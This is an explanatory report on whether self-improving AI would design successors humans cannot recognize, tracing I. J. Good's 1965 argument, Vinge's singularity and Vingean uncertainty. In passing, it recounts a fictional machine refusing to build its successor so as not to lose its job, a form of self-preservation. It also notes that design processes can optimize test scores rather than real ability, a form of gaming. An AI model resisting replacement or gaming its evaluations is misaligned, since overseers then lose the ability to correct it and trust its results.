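# The argument that self-improving AI would produce successor designs humans do not recognize

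## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems may one day do AI research. Once they do it better than people, each generation of systems will design the next, and later machines will be based on principles that no human devised. Specialists may then be unable to match those machines to any family of designs they know, and deep learning, the method behind today's AI, will be only an early stage in the history of the field.

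The first step of this argument dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines still. By 2026 companies had built businesses around the idea, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists four young firms, including Recursive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he strongly expects the present speed of progress could last until AI systems drive their own development. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field divided over whether such a process is possible at all. Experts gathered by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, in July 2025 reached no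 consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off.

### What deep learning consists of

Deep learning builds AI by adjusting numbers. Engineers fix a plan of layers and connections, the architecture, and leave open the numerical strength of each connection, the weights. In mathematical terms the system is a function f with weights θ. It takes an input x, say a stretch of text, and returns an output f(x; θ), such as a probability for each word that might come next. An objective L(θ) measures how badly these outputs fit the data, averaged over many examples. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step an enormous number of times:

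θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for every weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, with the small number η controlling how far. If the objective is a reward to raise instead of an error to lower, the minus sign becomes a plus.

Model, objective and training procedure are separate choices. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain this in the *Applied Math and Machine Learning Basics* part of their textbook *Deep Learning*, and add that the same framework covers methods that are not deep. A future system could therefore use the same framework without being deep learning.

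Today's language models are one set of these choices. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes how they are built and used. Developers first train a large transformer (an architecture from 2017 that weighs each word of a text against the others) to predict human-written text. They then tune it in several stages, some of which reward it for succeeding at tasks, and freeze the weights. In use, the model gains further ability by working through a problem at length before it answers.

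People choose a model's architecture, objective and data, but not its weights. Pachocki therefore calls AI "grown more than designed" and compares studying a finished model to neuroscience, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside it but still cannot fully describe how it works as a whole. The contents of current models are thus already obscure to the people who build them. The argument about successors concerns a model's design, which specialists do understand in current models. Any specialist can say what kind of system a transformer is and how it got its weights.

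"Leaving deep learning behind" could mean replacing any one of its parts, or all of them. Several of the candidates below come from Genewein and colleagues.

| Part | In today's language models | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The transformer | Mamba, a design whose cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text; networks of spiking neurons, which signal in pulses |
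| Weights | Billions of numbers, frozen after training | Weights that go on changing in use; knowledge stored as readable program code |
| Gradient descent | The step above, repeated | Trial and selection among many variants; a procedure nobody has yet thought of |
| Objective | Predict the next word, then earn reward on tasks | Reward from the start |
| Data | Human text, plus a growing share of machine-made tasks | Experience that the system gathers by acting |
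| Hardware | Digital chips | Analog chips, or chips that imitate nerve cells |

Changing one row is a much smaller change than changing six. A Mamba network trained on text by gradient descent is still deep learning in the ordinary sense. The forum post *For the Record* predicts that superintelligence will not come out of deep learning, and its definition includes deep learning architectures that do not exist yet. Under that definition, replacing the transformer would not settle whether the prediction is correct.

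### Paradigm, successor, self-improvement, explosion

A paradigm is the shared set of methods within which a field makes improvements, and AI's current paradigm is deep learning. Genewein and colleagues distinguish *evolutions* of the paradigm, such as adding a long-term memory, from *paradigm shifts*, such as a completely new architecture or optimization procedure. The two can be hard to tell apart. Genewein and colleagues count lengthy reasoning before an answer as part of the current paradigm, whereas *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the first reasoning models as examples of new paradigms. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander arranges the landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024 as an evolutionary tree, in which paradigms differ by degree, as species do by how long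 ago they shared an ancestor. He asks how new a paradigm human-level AI would need.

A successor is an AI system designed mainly by earlier AI systems. No current model clearly qualifies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. People were still closely involved in most of the work.

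Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems take part in the next round. The phrase probably comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and writers use it loosely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions are so broad that almost any technology would meet them, while others require full automation. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term much as this report does. He includes both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, whether the gains accelerate or soon run out. The improvement also doesn't have to be done by a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can pass through many AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing infrastructure.

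This argument depends more on what the loop improves than on who runs it. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes, which they name after human evolution. The genetic route changes the next system's code and is the only one that changes its design. On the memetic route, a system produces data, tools or proofs that later systems learn from. The cooperative route relies on a division of labour among many systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games, while its design stayed fixed. Most current research is similarly contained. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside standard. Loops that also rewrite the standard were rare.

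Good's term "intelligence explosion" refers to the rapid growth in machine ability that would follow once machines design better machines. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which capability reaches infinity in finite time. A simple equation shows where that could come from. Let A stand for the quality of AI algorithms and suppose that they improve at the rate

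dA/dt = Aᵏ

If k is below 1, each gain makes the next one proportionally smaller and growth slows. If k equals 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the growth rate climbs as A rises, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. A real process would run out of chips, energy or time before then, but k above 1 would be a dramatic event even if it lasted only briefly. Both definitions concern only pace, so an explosion made up entirely of better transformers would satisfy either.

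### The five premises

The full argument needs five premises.

1. AI systems come to design AI better than people do.
2. Much better designs exist, and insight keeps finding them.
3. The designer can reach those designs from where it starts.
4. The designer would choose to build them.
5. Those designs lie outside the families of design that humans know.

Premise 1 has the most direct evidence. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took them a few seconds in 2023. They also report that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Design also involves deciding what to work on, and Chen and colleagues, following Anthropic's account, say this is the main job humans still do.

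Premise 2 combines two separate claims, since better designs may exist and yet take more and more effort to find. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even full automation may not cause one if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some input, such as computing power, stalls the loop.

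Premise 3 is about the route to a new design. A process that improves a design by small steps can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the design worse even though a far better one exists. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, rejects this worry. It predicts that AI will find paradigm shifts more readily than human chip architects do, because few people have deep knowledge of all the distant fields that such shifts have come from. The paper also cites the success of automated search in Go and chess. This analogy is weaker than the point about breadth of knowledge, because a board game has fixed rules and a perfect test of who won, and the search for a new kind of AI has neither.

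"Choose" in premise 4 means selecting a design, with or without desires. The chooser may be a company or an automated pipeline that keeps whichever design scores highest in the short term. Either could pass over a better design. Genewein and colleagues observe that a new paradigm may show its advantages only at large scale, and that reaching that scale would take heavy investment and a lot of engineering with tools that may not suit it.

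The argument needs premise 5 because the other four could all be true even if the best successors were improved transformers. In the weaker sense, "outside" means that specialists cannot recognize a design but can follow an explanation of it. In the stronger sense, it means that no explanation helps. There is little experience to go on so far. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, found no AI discovery comparable to the most transformative ones in the history of science. It also warned that theories produced by AI could become hard for people to evaluate or even understand.

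A reader who assigns each of the five premises an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should assign the conclusion only about 33%, because the doubts compound.

### Speed and strangeness

People in this debate often forecast both that AI progress would be fast and that its products would be strange, but neither forecast implies the other. In the table below, "fast" means that years of progress happen in months or less, and "strange" means that premise 5 is true of the systems developers actually build.

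| Case | What it would look like | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and familiar | AI researchers turn out ever better transformers at great speed | 1 and 2, with high returns to insight; 3 and 4 hold almost automatically, because the better designs are close by; 5 is false |
| Fast and strange | Each generation soon departs from anything in the textbooks | All five, with high returns in premise 2 |
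| Slow and familiar | AI helps with research, and each gain costs more than the last | None |
| Slow and strange | Decades of costly machine research end in an unfamiliar kind of system | All five, but premise 2 only in a weak form: finds keep coming, at a rising price |

Once AI does the designing, speed depends mainly on how strongly premise 2 holds. The strangeness of the designs depends on premise 5, and premises 3 and 4 become demanding only if premise 5 is true.

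The fast and familiar case has something of a precedent. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, largely through many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. AI systems that found such changes ten times faster could speed up progress a great deal without discovering any new principle. Pachocki expects something similar. He regards automated research as a more dramatic form of what OpenAI already does, which is to turn more computing power into more intelligence.

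Slow progress could make strange designs more likely. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts will probably come when current methods hit a ceiling, because researchers then have the most reason to look elsewhere. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, covers human researchers who are already putting money behind alternatives. Their designs would be new, but they would not be successors designed by AI, and their inventors would recognize them.

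The two forecasts may still be correlated. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes recent work in which scaling, paradigm change and self-improvement all happen at the same time. A faster designer also tries more candidate designs in a year, including odd ones. How many of these designs are both better and unfamiliar depends on premises 3 and 5, and the speed of the search is not evidence for either premise.

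## I. J. Good's argument of 1965 and what it assumed about machine design

Irving John Good was a statistician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. He argued for an explosion in at least three publications, which differ in what explodes and in how the first machine comes about. The famous 1965 passage is a few sentences near the start of a long paper, most of which is about brains, memory and the meaning of words. The rest of the paper contains most of his ideas about the design of such machines.

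### Three versions

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial nerve cells that would learn to tell shapes apart without exact programming. At the end of the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) described a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, it would take only a short time to go from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

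In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described the steps toward that machine and their relative costs. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but making it the equal of a baby Newton or better would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Science would then undergo "explosive" development, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

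*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in 1965 in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Good had drafted it two years earlier from two conference talks. He now defined his machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In this version, the machine designs better machines, and intelligence itself explodes, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

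### From a better designer to an explosion

With the steps that Good left unstated, the argument of 1965 goes as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity (the definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. People designed this machine (unstated).
5. A far better designer than people can design a better machine than this one (unstated).
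6. The same holds for the better machine and its own successor, and so on, with little delay at each step (unstated).
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound, mostly because of the definition. It covers every intellectual activity, so nobody can object that the machine might be brilliant at mathematics and poor at engineering. But a machine that meets such a broad definition is much harder to build than one that is only brilliant at mathematics.

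Step 5 is weaker than it looks because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while a project costing 100 million dollars employs many people, who also draw on decades of earlier work. A machine could surpass each of them and still design less well than the group. Good's 1962 essay suggests a partial answer, since he expected machines to communicate so closely that several could act as one. Step 5 also fails if the first machine is already close to the best that anyone could build. A superior designer might then find a cheaper way to make it without making it any more intelligent.

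The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated step 6 as a mathematical induction and named the assumption it needs the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gave three ways in which it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or the gains may shrink, so that a 10% increase in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines never stop improving, but they don't get far:

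1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The infinite series of machines levels off about 21% above its starting point. Since 2008, writers have argued about which pattern to expect. They discuss this in terms of returns to insight, meaning how much further improvement each new piece of understanding makes possible.

In 1962 Good allowed that machines might meet a "ceiling", at which they would translate languages and write poetry at great speed but without much inspiration, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He added in a note that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might have insuperable problems of organization, as countries and businesses sometimes do. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a larger head would make them top-heavy, a constraint that a machine would escape. An editor of the volume inserted a further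 doubt in brackets, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. These doubts do not rule out an explosion, but they make "unquestionably" too strong a word. Good used it in both 1962 and 1965, but the 1965 passage leaves out the earlier doubts.

Good's argument supports the first two of the five premises set out earlier. Even if all seven of its steps hold, it does not support the fifth, that the better designs lie outside the families people know. "Better" here means more capable at intellectual work, and none of the steps concerns the principles on which a machine operates. In his restatement, Chalmers suggests restricting the induction to systems that share some property, such as a type of architecture, because proportionality probably does not hold for every possible system. The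 argument then needs only that each system of this type can produce a better one of the same type. An explosion could therefore occur entirely within one family of designs, and the argument is easier to defend if the successors never leave that family.

### Twice the cost

The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, paraphrases this as getting superintelligence "for a few dollars more", though Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would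 cost $100 billion, or ten dollars per neuron, so doubling the cost would add another $100 billion.

Good gave no derivation for the factor of two. It fits his 1962 ladder, where the step from an ordinary baby to Newton is tiny compared with the steps below it. It also fits a remark in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that most of the struggle will lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape. If human abilities occupy a narrow band of a long scale, a builder who reaches that band needs only a little more effort to pass it. But an ultraintelligent machine must by definition far surpass everyone at everything, not just pass Newton. Good's paper also contains a possible counterexample, if the extra money only buys more of the same parts. He cites an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and adds that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.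 If they are not, tripling the number of neurons is not enough for ultraintelligence.

Good's remarks about design support an intelligence explosion better than his remark about cost. He supposed that a well-designed machine of about 10⁹ components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed machine of 10¹³ components might be equally good. On these numbers, good design is worth a factor of 10,000 in components, far more than a doubling. If people built the careless version first, it could look for a design that did the same work with a ten-thousandth of the parts, or one that used all the parts to much greater effect. But Good offered the figures only as an example, and even if they are right, a very good designer might exhaust the 10,000-fold improvement in a generation or two.

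### The machine Good expected

Good wrote in the opening paragraphs of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the first such machine would most likely "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry".

Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", mainly because of how many neurons the brain uses at once. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain does, but the human cortex has some five billion neurons working in parallel, so a machine that did one thing at a time would still fall short by a factor of thousands. He drew the same conclusion from human memory. Nerve signals are too slow for the brain to go through its memories one after another, so it must search a great many at once, and Good thought that imitating this would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. He was not certain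 of any of this. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may use much of its capacity to compensate, so a machine with reliable parts might need less parallelism.

Good suggested that each artificial neuron could contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. An ordinary computer and a large store of information would assist the network. People would teach the machine much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. It would have to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor.

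Much of this resembles today's AI, which also depends on large networks, parallel hardware, language and, in part, reward. But Good forecast neural networks without forecasting deep learning, because his learning rule is different. In his scheme, each connection has a fixed set of possible strengths. It has a small probability of moving up one step when it has helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small probability of moving down one when it goes unused for a while. Unlike gradient descent, this procedure does not measure an error or calculate how the error depends on each connection.

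Good was also less sure of the forecast than the opening of his paper suggests. By the end, he allows that the first machine might not contain a vast neural network. In a 1996 interview that Barrat quotes, Good recalled having thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine.

Good was also drawn to networks because, as he pointed out in his lecture, engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. He argued too that a large enough network with random connections would contain every smaller network it could need, so that randomness solves some design problems "by simply evading them". In a note of 1962 he said that people would tend to speak of a machine making a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected reinforcement to produce such judgements. He therefore foresaw machines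 that their makers would only partly understand, even though people had chosen the design. Pachocki's remark that current models are grown more than designed describes the same situation more than sixty years later.

### Meaning as a saving

Good also argued that an intelligent machine would resemble a brain, starting from communication engineering. A noisy line distorts pulses, so equipment at the far end replaces each distorted pulse with a clean one, a process engineers call regeneration. A listener does something similar with speech. She hears one of countless variants of a sound, takes it as a particular word, and remembers the word but not the exact sound, which leaves her less to store. Good thought that understanding was the last stage in this process. Many sentences express the same proposition, and people usually remember the proposition rather than the wording.

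Storing meanings instead of wordings can greatly reduce what memory has to hold. Suppose that every proposition has m possible wordings and that the mind associates N pairs of propositions. If memory held each wording separately, each pair would need m² associations between wordings, or m²N in total. Good took m to be 100, which he called a pure guess. Storing meanings would then reduce the number of stored propositions by a factor of 100 and the number of associations by a factor of 10,000. The reduction in associations matters more for recall, because people usually need several related facts in mind before they can recall another. Even with only ten wordings per proposition, the number of associations would fall by a factor of 100.

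A machine also uses resources for everything it stores, so Good expected meaning to be just as important for economy in a machine as in a brain, and he concluded that both would have to embody it physically. He adapted his theory of the brain from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In this theory, a thought corresponds to a large assembly of neurons that are active together for about half a second. When the assembly breaks up, some smaller groups within it, which Good named subassemblies, stay active for several seconds more. The meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies it leaves behind, and two statements are close in meaning if they leave similar ones. Good recommended a similar arrangement for the machine as "a promising approach".

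This is an early argument for what is now called convergent design, in which different designers arrive at similar solutions because the problem and its limits allow few good ones. The argument is much stronger for function than for mechanism, because the saving comes from having one internal item for each meaning, whatever the item consists of. Good relied on analogy with the brain to argue that these items would be subassemblies, and he admitted that the theory was speculative. He noted that economy matters especially when the price is exceedingly high, as he expected for the first machine, so cheap storage would weaken the argument. He also did not expect the machine to economize in everything. It could record all its experiences on photographic film, with accurate times, and so have perfect recall in addition to a memory like the brain's.

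### What Good declined to predict

Good forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a neural network and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He then asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is the first statement of the idea that successors may rest on principles nobody can foresee, and Good gave no argument for it. He was declining to guess, so his question is compatible both with machines built on wholly unfamiliar principles and with a long series of better neural networks.

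Good had avoided a similar question in 1962. He saw no need to work out how the machines would communicate with one another, because he thought they would suggest the method themselves. He then guessed that they would be organized hierarchically.

The phrase "out of all recognition", which looks more like a prediction, comes from Good's answer to a different worry. It concerns the fourth premise, that the designer would choose to build the better design. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". In 1962 he had given the example of it becoming larger. A machine might grow this way until nobody could tell it was the same machine, while specialists could still see at a glance what kind of machine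 it was.

Directly after his question about later principles, Good added that man would probably build the machine "in his own image". The sentence begins with "But", as if answering the question, yet it can apply only to the first machine, the only one people would design. The remark fits the rest of the paper, in which the machine has a network like the brain's, learns as a child does and handles meanings as people do. Good repeated it unchanged in 1998, in a biographical note for an award. By then, according to Barrat, he suspected that building such a machine early would cause human extinction, whereas the paper had opened by saying that human survival depended on its early construction.

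Another passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* bears on whether later machines would keep a familiar design. Good was tempted to believe, with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, that "a very wide class of machines" might behave intelligently if they had enough interconnections and internal states. That suggests many designs could work. But Good had just drawn the idea from large, partly random networks, so the machines in this class could all be networks of that kind.

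The other passage describes a different way to get the economy of meaning, which is to invent a "canonical language" in which all wordings of a statement reduce to one standard form. A machine using it would gain the same economy as a brain by quite different means. Good set the idea aside because the language's inventor would first have to solve all the problems of semantics, whereas a neural network might learn to handle meaning through reinforcement. He thought the language would be extremely difficult to design, perhaps logically impossible, and suggested that "perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" This is the closest he came to naming a principle that a later machine might use and people could not, though he could explain the idea behind it in a single paragraph.

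## Vinge and the difficulty of predicting a smarter designer

Good doubted that he could guess what principles later machines would use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, went further and argued that people can no longer foresee where progress leads once minds greater than human ones drive it. He first encountered the problem while writing fiction.

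### The opaque wall

Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero, as the SF Encyclopedia notes, is a chimpanzee with raised intelligence and a link to a computer. The natural sequel was a story about the first human with such powers, but when Vinge tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Such a story is difficult because its author has to supply the thoughts of a character who is cleverer than the author. Arbital, a reference site about AI safety for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, opens its article *Vingean uncertainty* with Vinge's account of the episode.

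Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in a short column in *Omni* in January 1983. The column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, mentions that a writer can keep the future world intelligible by putting a nuclear war between the present and the story. The entry also quotes a 2001 recollection in which Vinge said the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. This argument has a gap, because people have learned a great deal about how living cells work without having created them.

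The best-known version of this argument is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay written for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. Vinge named the mathematician John von Neumann and Good as forerunners. Von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. In Vinge's view, Good had described runaway self-improvement but not its most disturbing consequences, such as that the machine would not be anyone's tool.

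Vinge's thesis is about smarter minds in general, and only partly about machine design. He allows for superhuman intelligence in computers, in networks together with their users, in people closely linked to computers and in biologically improved humans. The difficulty of prediction would apply to all four, including cases in which no machine designs another.

Vinge's claim about how little can be known beyond the singularity varies in strength. In a remark reproduced in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he called things beyond it "completely unknowable". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticize the idea, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge then gave a milder version, quoted in *Singularity* (Hanson 1998), in which superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively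 less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the form of the post-human world entirely open. Hanson found the milder version hard to object to, and granted that higher technologies might make possible styles of cognition radically different from ours. In the same debate, Finney (1998) pointed out that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

Even if the form of a successor design is entirely open, it could still be familiar. Vinge's milder thesis is therefore compatible with unrecognizable successors but is not a reason to expect them.

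### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge drew a distinction that bears more directly on design. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one that runs faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that three weeks for them would give him more than 57,000 years to plan his escape. Vinge also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

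Strong superhumanity is more than extra speed. Vinge could not say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then sped up might give a different result.

The remark about rewiring connects strong superhumanity with design, because getting a different kind of mind requires changing the design. Speeding up a mind doesn't change its design, so specialists who recognize the slow version will recognize the fast one. A fast mind of human quality could still do a thousand years of AI research in a day or two, and the results might surprise everyone, as the science of the year 3000 would. But minds like ours would have taken every step, and people could retrace the steps if they had the time.

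This change need not be large enough to satisfy the fifth premise, that better designs lie outside the families people know. Vinge called the difference between weak and strong superhumanity profound, but he illustrated it with dogs and humans, whose brains belong to one family of design. Their brains consist of the same kinds of cells and share a general plan, and any anatomist can recognize both as mammalian.

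His guesses about strongly superhuman minds are also less alien than the wall suggests. He thought such a mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for an intelligence made of many simpler parts. He also thought these minds would be able to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. Life as such a being might be very strange, but Vinge based his description on ideas that computer scientists already had in 1993. He also imagined the first superhuman machine arriving by accident, with its startled builders protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". In that scenario, the breakthrough comes from a small change to a design its makers know well.

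In notes from 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge gave design a larger role than he had before. He wrote that he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organize the parts into a superhuman whole. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add only three times as much to that maximum as a tenfold one, so raw computing power would be a very slow way to reach strong superhumanity.

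### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought about the singularity and divided Vinge's, which he called the Event Horizon, into a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this view, an observer must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move.

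Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as the machine. But they knew that it would try to win and that it was good at winning, so the strong claim does not follow from their inability to predict its moves. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which an observer of a sufficiently intelligent agent becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcomes.

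The Elo system, with which chess organizations rate players, puts a number on the second kind of confidence. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points the power of ten is 0.1, and the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is 0.01, and the expected score rises to about 0.99. In a ten-game match, that is 9.1 points in the first case and 9.9 in the second.

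This formula doesn't include any moves, so a spectator who has never learned the rules can use it. Even a master, however, cannot say how the stronger side will win. If the master has a 50% chance of guessing each of the machine's moves, and the guesses are independent, the chance of foreseeing all forty moves of a long game is (½)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

An observer's belief about the result of a chess game does not have to come from beliefs about the individual moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. On every turn, the observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players in any given position, but only Deep Blue is likely to win. The observer can expect different results from the same move forecasts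 because no human can calculate all the lines of play that follow from a position.

The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is clearest after a surprising move. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If it plays z when the observer expected x, it must have rated z above x, most likely because z has a merit the observer missed, so the observer should now expect to lose by more. If RandomBlue plays the same unlikely move, the observer should expect to beat it sooner, because the move was probably bad.

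### From chess to the design of machines

An observer of a smarter designer is in much the same position. An odd component in a machine is probably useful if it came from a highly capable designer and probably harmful if it came from an untested random generator. In both cases, the component's oddness does not show whether the whole machine belongs to a known family. The table sorts what an observer can say in advance about a smarter designer's product.

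| Feature of the product | Predictable? | Grounds, and where they give out |
|---|---|---|
| It meets its goal | Usually | The designer's ability; fails if the goal is out of reach or the observer has mistaken it |
| It obeys physics | Yes | The laws hold for every designer; fails only where people have the laws wrong |
| It suits the available materials | Usually | A poor fit wastes resources; fails if the designer can also make new materials or chips |
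| Its mechanism | Rarely | To describe the mechanism in advance is to do the designing |

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* mentions someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. If a traveller had told him what the device was for, he could have predicted that it would cool the room and that its housing would be solid. He could not have predicted that a fluid would evaporate at low pressure inside the room and condense at high pressure outside it, because he knew nothing of the physics involved. The engineers who invented the device had brains like his, so even a designer of ordinary human intelligence can be unpredictable to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge.

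People can sometimes work out part of a mechanism from its materials or its designer's goals. An Arbital article describes people finding a huge alien machine whose purpose they do not know. They could guess from its metal pipes that something had to keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that it had to carry electricity with little loss. The same reasoning supports some weak forecasts. Any designer who must move a lot of electricity efficiently will probably choose a material with low resistance. In a very simple, closed problem, the forecast can be exact. People already know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not surprise them by playing better.

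The comparison with chess has two weaknesses. First, Elo ratings summarize many past games played under the same rules, while the first machine to design AI better than people can will have no long record of such designs. The second premise, that much better designs exist and insight keeps leading to them, also remains in dispute. A prediction that the machine's product will be better is therefore less secure than a prediction that a player rated 400 points higher will win. Second, "meets its goal" refers to the goal that the design process actually serves. If that process rewards high test scores, an observer can predict high scores, but perhaps not the ability the test was supposed to measure.

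The other weakness, which matters more for the question of strangeness, is that spectators could list every legal move open to Deep Blue, even though they did not know which one it would choose. An AI designer has no such list of options, and its best one may be something nobody has thought of. Arbital has a separate term for this, cognitive uncontainability. According to Arbital, it should occur wherever a problem is rich enough that more computing power keeps turning up better solutions. AI design is probably such a problem. But a solution nobody has thought of may still be just a new way to connect the layers of a transformer, so uncontainability makes some novelty likely without showing how much to expect.

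### A proof that superintelligence is unpredictable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to put the matter beyond doubt with a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

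1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
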